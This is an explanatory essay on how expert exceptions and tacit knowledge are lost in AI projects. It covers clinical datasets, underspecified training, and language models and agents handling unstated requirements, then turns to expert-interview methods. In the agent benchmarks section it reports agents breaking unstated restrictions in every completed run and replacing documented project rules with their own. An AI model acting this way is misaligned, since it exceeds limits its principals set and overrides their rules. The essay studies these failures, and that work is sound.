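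A single value can need an expert's explanation. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, analysed a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of zero. The zero meant that nobody had measured the heart rate or that somebody had assumed it was normal. Discarding patients with impossible heart rates would therefore have removed most of the dataset. Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, in *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, propose 12 questions for data scientists to discuss with experts at this stage, including what a missing value indicates. They warn that data scientists may otherwise learn only what they need for the task as they understand it.

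Sampling can then drop exceptions that everyone has labelled correctly. If the fuel surcharge disappears when diesel is cheap, and all the team's invoices come from a quarter when it was cheap, even a very large sample will contain no surcharges. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that automotive datasets mostly show sunny conditions and that the resulting models struggle in rain or at night.

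Hospitals differ in which tests they order and when. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that a powerful model will learn these local habits along with the signs of disease. A model trained on data from one hospital will therefore learn that hospital's exceptions but not those of its neighbours.

Sambasivan and colleagues describe a wildlife project in India whose developers deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predicted locations. The developers then worked with them more closely and learned that the data left out most of the poaching attacks, which the patrollers could have pointed out earlier. Following the model could have led to too many patrols in some areas and more poaching elsewhere.

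### When good handling hides a risk

The pneumonia data also concealed a more dangerous problem, which researchers discovered in the 1990s. As Caruana and colleagues recount, a project in the middle of that decade used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (On this scale 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.)

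The researchers were also testing a program that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. Staff were treating asthma as an exception. But the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed include asthma and not intensive care, so a model could learn only that asthma patients tended to survive. A test on held-back patients would not reveal the danger, because those patients had received the same care and a model that rated asthma as low-risk would score better.

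The researchers reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it but could not interpret the networks well enough to find what else needed fixing. They therefore judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

Their caution was justified. About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health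 Care*, the abstract of a talk about this work.

Lasko and colleagues dispute the usual diagnosis. In their view, the model correctly answered a question that its users were not asking:

- What the model estimated: P(death | patient's features, usual hospital care)
- What the decision required: P(death | patient's features, sent home)

The original researchers stated that they assumed the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for asthma. Changing the weight by hand hides the failure for one group, but the model still predicts the wrong quantity for everyone else.

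This seems right, and it means more data of the same kind would not have helped, because records of hospital patients can't show what happens to people who stay at home. But somebody still had to discover which patients broke the assumption, and the readable rule made that possible. Asking doctors beforehand which pneumonia patients they treated differently might have identified them sooner.

The same thing could happen in the invoice office. Over five years the clerks phone about 60 suppliers whose bank details have changed, uncover about 12 frauds, and pay the other 48 invoices. A fraud-detection system trained on the paid invoices would have 48 examples of changed bank details, none of which led to a loss. It would treat such changes as safe because the clerks' checks had kept the frauds out of its training data.

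### How often projects lose exceptions

Interviews are a good way to learn how an exception goes missing, since the people involved can describe who told whom and what nobody wrote down, but they can't establish how often it happens. The 92% figure from Sambasivan and colleagues is the share of interviewees who reported a cascade, not the share of projects that had one or of exceptions that were lost. The researchers recruited through developer communities and personal contacts, so the 53 interviewees are not a random sample of AI developers. The share who reported a cascade from poor knowledge of the field ranged from 25% in the United States to 57.1% in the African countries, but those percentages represent only four people out of 16 and eight out of 14.

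These accounts could overstate how often exceptions are lost, because people who agree to talk about data problems may have had more of them than most. But people can't report an exception they never noticed losing, so the accounts could also understate the loss. Only two of the 45 practitioners in Nahar and colleagues' study were domain experts, and none were clients, so the evidence on missing expertise comes mostly from people without that expertise.

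The two automotive papers support the earlier finding that lost context and poor documentation damage training data, but they list the same 20 interviewees, so they count as one piece of evidence. In the paper on annotation errors, Saeeda and colleagues began with 64 codes, or types of problem, and removed those with three mentions or fewer while reducing the list to 18. They discuss some of the rarer problems separately, but the number of mentions is a poor measure of importance for rare cases, because only one interviewee may have seen the most serious failure.

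To measure a real rate of loss, researchers would need to list the exceptions that experts know at the start of many projects, then check which ones remain after each hand-off. The invoice firm could do this on a small scale by checking whether each of the four exceptions in its table appears in the requirements, the labelling guide and the finished labels.

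## What a trained system does in cases its specification leaves out

Suppose the invoice firm runs this check and finds that fuel surcharges never reached the finished labels. A system trained on those labels will still decide what to do with every haulier's invoice. A classifier, the usual kind of model for this job, calculates a score for each possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. If "pay" scores 1.0 and "reject" scores 2.0, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities of 27% and 73%, and the system rejects the invoice. The classifier can calculate scores for any invoice, even one in a currency that never appeared in training, so it always returns an answer, whereas an expert system could reach no conclusion when none of its rules applied.

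The builders can have the system send a clerk every invoice on which the higher of its two probabilities is below, say, 90%. This helps with some unfamiliar cases, but not with the surcharges. If every training invoice more than 2% over its order is labelled "reject", the system will give "reject" a probability near 100% for a haulier's invoice that is 4% over, because its training data contains no exceptions.

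### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In that example the labels give the wrong answer. Often they give no answer at all. Suppose the firm trains on the clerks' past decisions instead, and consider only the invoices that are 3% to 6% over their orders (leaving steel aside). Every one that the clerks paid came from a haulier and had a line reading "fuel surcharge". Every one that they rejected came from another kind of supplier and had no such line. These two yes-or-no features make four combinations, and the data cover only two of them. The other two could each go either way, so 2² = 4 rules fit the data perfectly:

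| Rule: pay if the invoice has | Haulier, no fuel line | Other supplier, fuel line |
|---|---|---|
| A haulier as supplier | Pay | Reject |
| A fuel line | Reject | Pay |
| Both | Reject | Reject |
| Either | Pay | Pay |

The clerks follow the third rule, since they accept fuel surcharges from hauliers and nothing else.

Now the firm trains the same model twice, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. One run produces the first rule and the other the second. On 10,000 test invoices like the old ones, the two models give identical answers. Both score 98.8%, handling the 380 surcharges correctly and missing the other 120 exceptions. Then hauliers start charging for waiting time, and 50 of their invoices come in 5% over with no fuel line. Five landscapers add a fuel line to their invoices. The first model wrongly pays 50 invoices and the second wrongly pays five. Nobody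 at the firm chose between the two rules, and they had no basis for choosing from the test scores. If a third feature had coincided with these two in the data, 2⁶ = 64 rules would have fitted.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. To see how such models differ, they retrained models, changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of one image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

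They found the same thing in a model that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Ten versions differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but behaved quite differently on the fifth.

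The random seed explains only part of the failure on pixelated images, because all 50 copies lost more than 50 points and the differences between them were much smaller. A shared fault like this can also come from the data. Retraining the pneumonia model ten times, for example, would probably have produced ten models that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Disagreement between retrained copies therefore reveals a gap in the specification, but the copies can agree and still be wrong.

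### What a language model does without being told

A firm that uses an existing language model now writes a prompt instead of assembling a training set. The model's earlier training often leads it to behave sensibly in cases the prompt doesn't cover. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and they rotated which 10 so that they could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without an instruction.

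Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. This share was highest, at 70.7%, for format requirements such as opening with a summary. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as including a reminder about visas when a trip is abroad.

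Exceptions have the same form, such as "if the supplier is a haulier, allow up to 6%". For a firm's own exceptions, 22.9% is probably too high an estimate. A model can learn to mention visas and the weather from plenty of published travel advice, but it has no similar source for the practices of one accounts office.

Behaviour that nobody asked for is also less stable. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. An invoice system might likewise pay surcharges without any instruction and stop after an update. The firm would have no test to detect the change, because it had never noticed the requirement.

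Stating every requirement in the prompt also hurt performance. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Some requirements conflicted with one another. Others were met less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

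They therefore built a program that searches for the set of requirements to include in the prompt that satisfies the most requirements overall, stated or not. Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, so the program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next and stopped after nine. It gained 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. A second program, which rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement, gained 5.8 points. Both gained less than one point on travel advice. Both needed an automatic checker for every requirement, so they can help a developer decide which known exceptions to state but cannot find unknown ones.

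### Hidden requirements in newer tests

Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but these still do far worse when a requirement goes unstated. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps using software tools. Each of their 64 software and research tasks had five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two, but an agent could work out the others from the project's code and records or by running experiments. In their example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. An agent can see from the logs that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

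With all five requirements written down, the eight leading models completed between 60.9% and 82.8% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 64.1% to 10.9%. A task counted as a success only if the agent met all five requirements, which makes the fall look steeper. The share of requirements GPT-5.6-Sol met fell from 88.8% to 48.8%, which is still a large loss given that the agent could have found the missing requirements.

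The agents did better on tasks where a mistake caused a visible failure. With the partial instruction, they kept 56% to 81% of their full score on software tasks, where running the program could expose a violation, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks, where they had to work out the requirement from the records. Unwritten office exceptions are more like the research tasks, since paying a fraudulent invoice, for example, produces no error message.

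*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the kinds of information an instruction can lack. It tests 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that manages a model's tools and memory) on 48 tasks.

| Missing from the instructions | Agent completed the task | Agent completed it and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Information needed to do the work | 21.0% | 19.4% |
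| Restrictions on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so anyone would notice it. In the test, leaving out a restriction didn't change the completion rate, but agents broke a rule in every run they completed. The test's design is partly responsible for these violations, because it put forbidden tools within easy reach and judged agents by rules they had never seen. But an employer does much the same when it automates a job without finding out its unwritten rules, and a manager who counted finished tasks wouldn't notice that the rules were being broken.

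### Conventions that agents miss without noticing

The agents in Liu and colleagues' test could have found what they needed in the project. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied conventions that programmers learn by working on a project and rarely write down. A coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of tasks from specialised software projects. Giving it all the existing code that the correct solution relied on raised this to only about 23%, and adding the agent's own summaries of that code made little further difference.

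One task was to write a function that sets up a document search engine. The project puts every query into a standard template before converting it into numbers for the search. Documents need the same template to match queries properly, but no file states this. The agent's code left the template out. It also failed to register its language model in a shared directory, so other parts of the program silently fell back on a default model. The code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent never looked for either convention, and its recorded reasoning contained no sign that anything might be missing.

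To recover such conventions, Jiang and colleagues blanked out working functions and had the agent rewrite them. They ran both versions on the same inputs and turned the differences into short notes on what to do and when. The agent then received a note automatically whenever it opened the relevant code, since an agent will not search for something it does not know it is missing. With these notes, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 19.1% to 32.1% and GPT-5.5's from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained only 1.5 points.

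More than half the tasks still failed, so missing conventions were not the only difficulty. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with, which in software comes from the original function. The invoice firm has its clerks' past decisions, but a payment record would not show an agent that a clerk had phoned the supplier first.

### Whether agents ask

An agent could make up for an incomplete instruction by asking about it, but language models have generally not done so. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told simply to answer, the models nearly always did, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The title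 overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous.

More recent models ask somewhat more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where the users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole test, the models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the user had already said.

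Agents are more likely to ask when they are stuck than when they are about to break an unwritten rule. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success rates would have risen if every agent that asked had received the full instructions. The rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, because few agents asked about them.

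When a request leaves out details, a system's output can still look convincing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from the questions they gave to three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports. The reports covered less of what the user wanted, but their citations supported their claims as well as before. Most often, the agents showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing. More of their search terms came from neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they filled the gaps with what they had learned in training.

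Developers can change this behaviour. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of underspecified instructions. Simply telling an agent to ask first also works, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, showed with 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. They ran two of their nine models under three conditions:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna: projects passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: projects passed |
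|---|---|---|
| First request only | 6% | 5% |
| First request and answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap, but the client answering them was another language model that had the complete requirements, and a third model checked its replies. A real client would leave out some of the requirements.

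Answers also help less once an agent has started working from a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, which averaged 90% when given all the information at once and 65% when given the same information piece by piece. The models tended to guess missing details early and to keep relying on their first attempt after the user had supplied the correct details. Those models are now out of date, but the agents that Liu and colleagues tested a year later still fell short after four attempts with feedback. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 29.7%, less than half its score with complete instructions.

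An agent trained to ask about vague instructions may still miss unwritten exceptions. The invoice firm's written rule is not vague, so an agent that reads it has no obvious reason to ask whether hauliers are an exception.

### Incomplete rewards and incomplete contracts

Some systems learn from a reward function, a formula that scores their behaviour, and designers leave things out of these too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues addressed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They proposed that a system should treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, bearing in mind the situations they were thinking of when they wrote it. In symbols:

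P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term is large when the written reward leads, in the training situations, to behaviour that the true reward would also score highly.

Suppose the invoice system earns $10 for each invoice it pays without a clerk's help. The reward function has no penalty for paying after a change of bank details, because no invoice in the training period had such a change. Taken literally, the function rewards paying in that case too. The missing penalty is no evidence that changed details are harmless, because designers who cared a great deal about bank details would have written the same function, since the omission made no difference to any training invoice. If the system initially assigns even a 1% probability to such a payment costing the firm $20,000, the average value of paying is $10 − 0.01 × $20,000 = −$190,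 and it should hold the invoice.

The paper's own example was a simulated robot whose designers had thought about dirt paths and grass but not lava. A robot that followed the written reward drove through the lava. Another allowed for the designers' oversight by planning for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible, and it went around. But a system that avoids everything new would also hold an invoice just because the supplier had a new logo. This caution also works only if the bank details are among the system's inputs.

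Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions with contracts, which also leave out most of what could happen because the parties cannot foresee everything and writing more terms costs money. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same job description would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply terms that the contract omits. The paper concludes that researchers should work on systems that can fill gaps from the same sources, since nobody will ever write a complete reward function.

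The comparison works well for vases, where almost everyone would agree on the missing term. Some customs are narrower, such as those of a trade. American commercial law lets a court use them to interpret a contract, but someone has to prove that the custom exists, for example by calling witnesses from the trade to describe the unwritten rule they follow.

### Whether more capable models will close the gap

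Many exceptions are common to accounts departments everywhere, such as fuel surcharges, duplicate invoices and fraudulent changes of bank details, so language models have plenty of text about them to learn from. Changed bank details are the costliest exception in the invented firm's table, and a capable model would very likely treat them as a warning sign without being told to. Better models also fill in more of what is left unstated. In Yang and colleagues' test, o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3.

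The main reason for doubt comes from Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*. Models answer questions more accurately when their training text contains more documents on the subject, and needs that nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to be in any document. They infer that accuracy on tacit knowledge is probably poor, though they did not measure it. The argument is weak for industry-wide customs, which people do write about, but strong for local ones. For example, no training text records which of the firm's hauliers has a fixed-price contract. Users can't be relied on to fill in the important parts either, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out.

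A capable agent could look for local customs in the firm's own files, and might find the haulier's contract there. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents to see how much an agent could learn this way. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something the work turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, which would be a great improvement on what agents do now. Someone still had to supply the other 48%.

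An agent that infers an exception also departs from a written rule, and it can be wrong to do so. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that the most common fault, in 25 of them, was the agent replacing a rule documented in the project with one of its own. An invoice agent that decided on its own to accept fuel surcharges would be right to accept 340 of the month's 380, but would overpay the fixed-price haulier on the other 40.

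Quinlan's point about identical cases also applies to firms. If a second firm has the same written rule and suppliers but its clerks reject fuel surcharges, a model that receives only the rule and the invoice will be wrong at one of the two, however capable it is. If 70% of firms pay surcharges, the best possible guess is right at 70% of firms. A better model can get closer to 70%, but to exceed that it needs information about the particular firm, from its files or staff.

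The results from Jiang and colleagues fit this. Without notes on a project's conventions, GPT-5.5 solved 16.0% of tasks, fewer than Qwen3.6-Plus at 26.0%. Adding the notes raised GPT-5.5 to 42.8% but Qwen3.6-Plus only to 27.5%. GPT-5.5's general ability was of little use in that agent until it also had the local knowledge. They compared only three models there, so this may not hold generally.

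## Interviewing and observing experts to find exceptions

A clerk at the invoice firm could say in a minute which haulier has a fixed-price contract, but probably only if something reminded them of it. Interview methods for skilled work therefore focus on particular cases instead of the job in general. They belong to cognitive task analysis, the family of methods used in the cricothyrotomy study. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites a review that classified more than 100 versions.

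An analyst should read the firm's documents before interviewing its experts. In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) recalls a study of people who interpret aerial photographs. He learned the basic terms before interviewing anyone, because asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have wasted her time. An analyst who already knows the 2% rule can spend the whole interview on exceptions to it.

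The documents are unlikely to contain those departures. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see toward the city centre. If fog still hid the tenth floor at 10 a.m., no pilot would take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable to her, but Hoffman thought no organisation would put it in a formal procedure.

### The critical decision method

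The best-established of these methods spends up to two hours on one difficult incident. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, presents it as a way to learn how experts make decisions in their natural setting. It has four steps:

1. Choose an incident. The expert recalls a real case that was hard to handle and in which their own decision mattered. Hoffman's shortened version simply asks for the most recent problem.
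2. Build a timeline. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, the interviewer writes down the events in order, and the expert corrects the result. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a US health agency's guide to a related method, advises including what the person noticed and thought as well as physical events such as alarms.
3. Probe the decision points. The interviewer asks what information the expert used at each one, where it came from, and how the case compared with typical ones. One of Hoffman's probes is "Did you need to modify the guidance?", and a yes very likely marks an exception.
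4. Ask "what if". The interviewer changes one detail of the story and asks whether the expert would have decided differently. The answers show where the exception begins and ends.

Suppose the analyst at the invoice firm starts with a general question and asks a clerk how she decides whether to pay. "If it's within 2% of the order we pay it, and otherwise it goes back," she answers. He has read that already. He then asks about the last invoice that took her more than a few minutes, and she remembers one from a packaging supplier. Together they draw up this timeline:

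| When | What happened | What the clerk thought |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | An invoice for $8,400 arrived | It matched the order, so the rule was to pay |
| Tuesday, 10:05 | She looked at the bank details | The last digits looked wrong, and the supplier file had a different account |
| Tuesday, 10:10 | She phoned the supplier and left a message | She had to hold the payment until someone confirmed the change |
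| Thursday, 9:30 | The supplier's bookkeeper rang back | The change was genuine, so she paid |

The analyst asks the expert which phone number she used to check the changed bank details. She took it from the firm's own file, because a fraudster who puts a new account number on an invoice can also put a new phone number on it. Two years ago a colleague called the number on the invoice, and the firm lost $100,000. The analyst now has the exception's trigger (changed bank details), its response (hold the payment and phone the number on file) and the reason for it.

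He then asks what she would do if the supplier had announced the change by email. She would still phone, since a fraudster could have sent the email. When he asks about an invoice for only $40, she pauses and says she might let it through, though she has never had one. Her answer is a guess, so he records the small invoice as an edge case for the finance manager to settle.

Neonatal nursing shows why the timeline matters. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes how experienced nurses recognise the onset of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. Each early sign is a small change that most babies in intensive care show at some point, so the nurses watch for signs that cluster or develop together. The teaching literature barely covered this skill, and a simple list of signs would leave out the pattern.

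Militello summarises the evidence that such interviews can be trusted. In one study, people gave the same account of an incident when asked again three and five months later. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who misremembers an incident can repeat the mistake five months later. In another study, nurses who had not taken part judged the findings accurate and useful, and the findings included expertise missing from existing training materials.

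### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method takes practice, and new interviewers struggle to get people to describe a good incident. Militello led a project to simplify the method for the US Navy, whose course designers and instructors were not psychologists. The result, applied cognitive task analysis, has three parts that an analyst can use separately.

The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which need difficult thinking. A clerk might list opening the invoice, matching it to the order, resolving differences, and approving payment, and pick out resolving differences as the difficult one. The analyst uses this rough map to decide where to spend the rest of the time.

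In a knowledge audit, the interviewer collects short examples instead of one long story. The interviewer asks about times when the expert improvised, noticed something others missed, or trusted their own judgment over the data or equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks what cues the expert used and what makes this part of the work hard, and enters the answers in a table. The question about overriding the data is especially useful for finding exceptions, because a clerk who has rejected a perfectly matching invoice can describe that case.

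In the simulation interview, the analyst supplies a difficult case and the expert works through it. The expert then identifies the main decisions, the cues behind them, and the mistakes a less experienced person would probably make. Every expert gets the same case, so their answers are easy to compare. But the analyst has to know of a difficult case to write one, so the interview is better for exploring an exception than for discovering it.

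Militello tested the methods with 23 psychology students who had no experience of cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the material as relevant and accurate. The result suggests that the invoice firm could train its own interviewers in a day. However, Militello was evaluating methods she had helped to develop, and she gives no figure for how much more these interviewers would find than people conducting ordinary interviews.

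### Thinking aloud and contrasting cases

An expert can also describe a case while working on it. In a think-aloud session, the clerk processes real invoices and says whatever passes through her mind, while the analyst says little beyond "keep talking". The analyst then marks in the transcript each piece of information the clerk used and each choice she made. The method doesn't depend on the clerk's memory of past cases, but she is unlikely to mention steps that have become automatic. If she rejects an invoice quickly without comment, the analyst should come back to it afterwards.

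A random stack of 100 invoices would contain about four fuel surcharges but would have only a 1% chance of containing a change of bank details. The analyst should therefore add some invoices on which the clerks departed from the written rule.

To contrast cases, the analyst puts two nearly identical invoices side by side, such as the haulier's and the stationer's, which were both 4% over their orders. He writes down the clerk's reason for treating them differently as a condition, "the supplier is a haulier". He then looks for another invoice that meets the condition and asks whether she would pay it too. If he picks one from the haulier with the fixed-price contract, she will say no, and he makes the condition more precise.

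Contrasts can also show which rule the clerks follow when their past decisions fit several, as with the four rules about hauliers and fuel lines. The analyst can ask a clerk about two made-up invoices, one from a haulier with no fuel line and one with a fuel line from a supplier that isn't a haulier. Each answer rules out half of the remaining rules, so two questions leave one. The clerk may be guessing if she has never seen such an invoice, so the analyst should also ask whether she has.

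### Observation and the DNV study

All of these methods use cases that somebody has selected. An observer sees whatever work comes up, including work that experts would not think to mention. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues followed surveyors at DNV, which inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors used. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 of them and ran tests with the same group every two or three months. Over nine months, the researchers interviewed nine people and spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers alongside them.

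One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding a ship to check every light certified for use in explosive surroundings, and he went on to find many other faults. Nothing in his checklist or software had prompted him, and he credited experience and "this gut feeling". The surveyors used cues such as fresh paint, an untidy deck, or signs of stress in the crew. They had tried to explain this in interviews, but the researchers did not properly understand it until they saw it happen.

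The observers also learned why surveyors avoided parts of the software. Work on a ship often stopped without warning, for example while the crew tested a tank for gas, and the surveyors used these short breaks to record faults. Entering a fault required so many clicks that they took photographs or made notes on paper instead. In interviews, the surveyors simplified their descriptions of the work and left out such details.

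DNV added a chat function partly to capture how surveyors solved problems, but the surveyors used it for simple questions and phoned each other about complicated ones. A company that trained a system on those chats would have plenty of examples, but few of the difficult cases where exceptions are most likely.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that a few days of observation are worthwhile and could have saved developers many hours, but they did not measure the time saved or count how many requirements each method found. The comparison with interviews also favours observation, because only three of the nine interviewees were surveyors and the interviews were mainly about the purpose of the software and how the developers had gathered requirements. The researchers don't appear to have used anything like the critical decision method, so the study does not show that observation would work better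 than a good interview about a particular ship.

Observation is expensive and often misses rare exceptions. DNV would have to pay for travel, protective equipment and the developers' lost working time. At the invoice firm, suppose five clerks share the work equally over 21 working days a month and an analyst sits with one of them for three days. He can expect to see about 11 fuel surcharges and three steel invoices, but he has only a 42% chance of seeing a re-sent invoice and a 3% chance of seeing a change of bank details, the costliest exception. The firm also needs interviews about memorable incidents, which have the opposite bias, because a clerk will remember the fraud scare for years but may never think of the surcharges.

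According to Sporsem and colleagues, earlier researchers seemed to accept that no technique had an advantage over structured interviews. Such overall comparisons can mislead when the aim is to find exceptions, since two methods may find the same number of requirements but different ones.

### Ambiguous answers as clues

A confusing answer in an interview can lead the interviewer to an exception. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, simulated 34 interviews in which people described software they wanted. Eleven of the interviewees were experts in fields such as art history, health care and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. The same analyst conducted every interview and noted 232 remarks that struck him as ambiguous, or about seven per interview.

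In their model, an analyst first interprets a remark and then checks whether that interpretation fits everything he has understood so far. Either step can fail. An art historian said that he attributed paintings by "connoisseurship", a term the analyst did not know. In other cases the analyst understood the words, but his interpretation contradicted something he had heard earlier. When he pointed out the problem, the explanation often revealed knowledge that the interviewee had left unstated.

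Suppose a clerk says, "We reject anything over 2%, apart from the usual ones." If the analyst asks which ones she means, she will tell him about the hauliers. But he may not ask if he assumes she means invoices that a manager has approved. That reading is wrong but plausible, so nothing alerts him to the mistake. Ferrari and colleagues recognise this danger, which limits the method because the analyst can learn only from ambiguities he notices.

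They also caution that their interviews were not a rigorous experiment and that their counts do not validate the idea. One analyst held the interviews and decided what was ambiguous, and nobody compared the results with those of an analyst who let ambiguous remarks pass. But asking about a puzzling phrase takes only a few seconds, so the advice is worth following even on weak evidence.

### How language models conduct interviews

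Skilled interviewers are scarce, but a language model could in principle interview every clerk in a large company. The simplest way to produce a follow-up question is to give the model the last few turns of the conversation and ask it what to say next. Shen, Singhal and Breaux did this with GPT-4o in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025). People rated its questions no worse than human interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and rated them higher when the model's instructions named a common interviewing mistake to avoid. No interviewee answered the questions, so the study does not show how much information they would have produced.

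Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, used such questions in live conversations. Their program monitored a video call, tracked which planned topics had come up, and gave the interviewer three short follow-up questions on request. They compared 21 untrained interviewers who had the program with 22 who had an hour of training instead. The interviewers with the program covered fewer topics on average (9.6 versus 14.5) but asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.43 versus 1.15). More follow-ups should help an interviewer find the limits of an exception, but covering fewer topics makes it easier to miss an exception completely.

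*SparkMe*, an AI interviewer, makes this trade-off explicit. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, score an interview as

U = αC − βL + γE

where C is the coverage of planned topics, L is the length of the interview, and E is the coverage of relevant topics that nobody had planned. Every few turns, the program simulates how the conversation might continue in different directions and recommends the one with the highest expected score.

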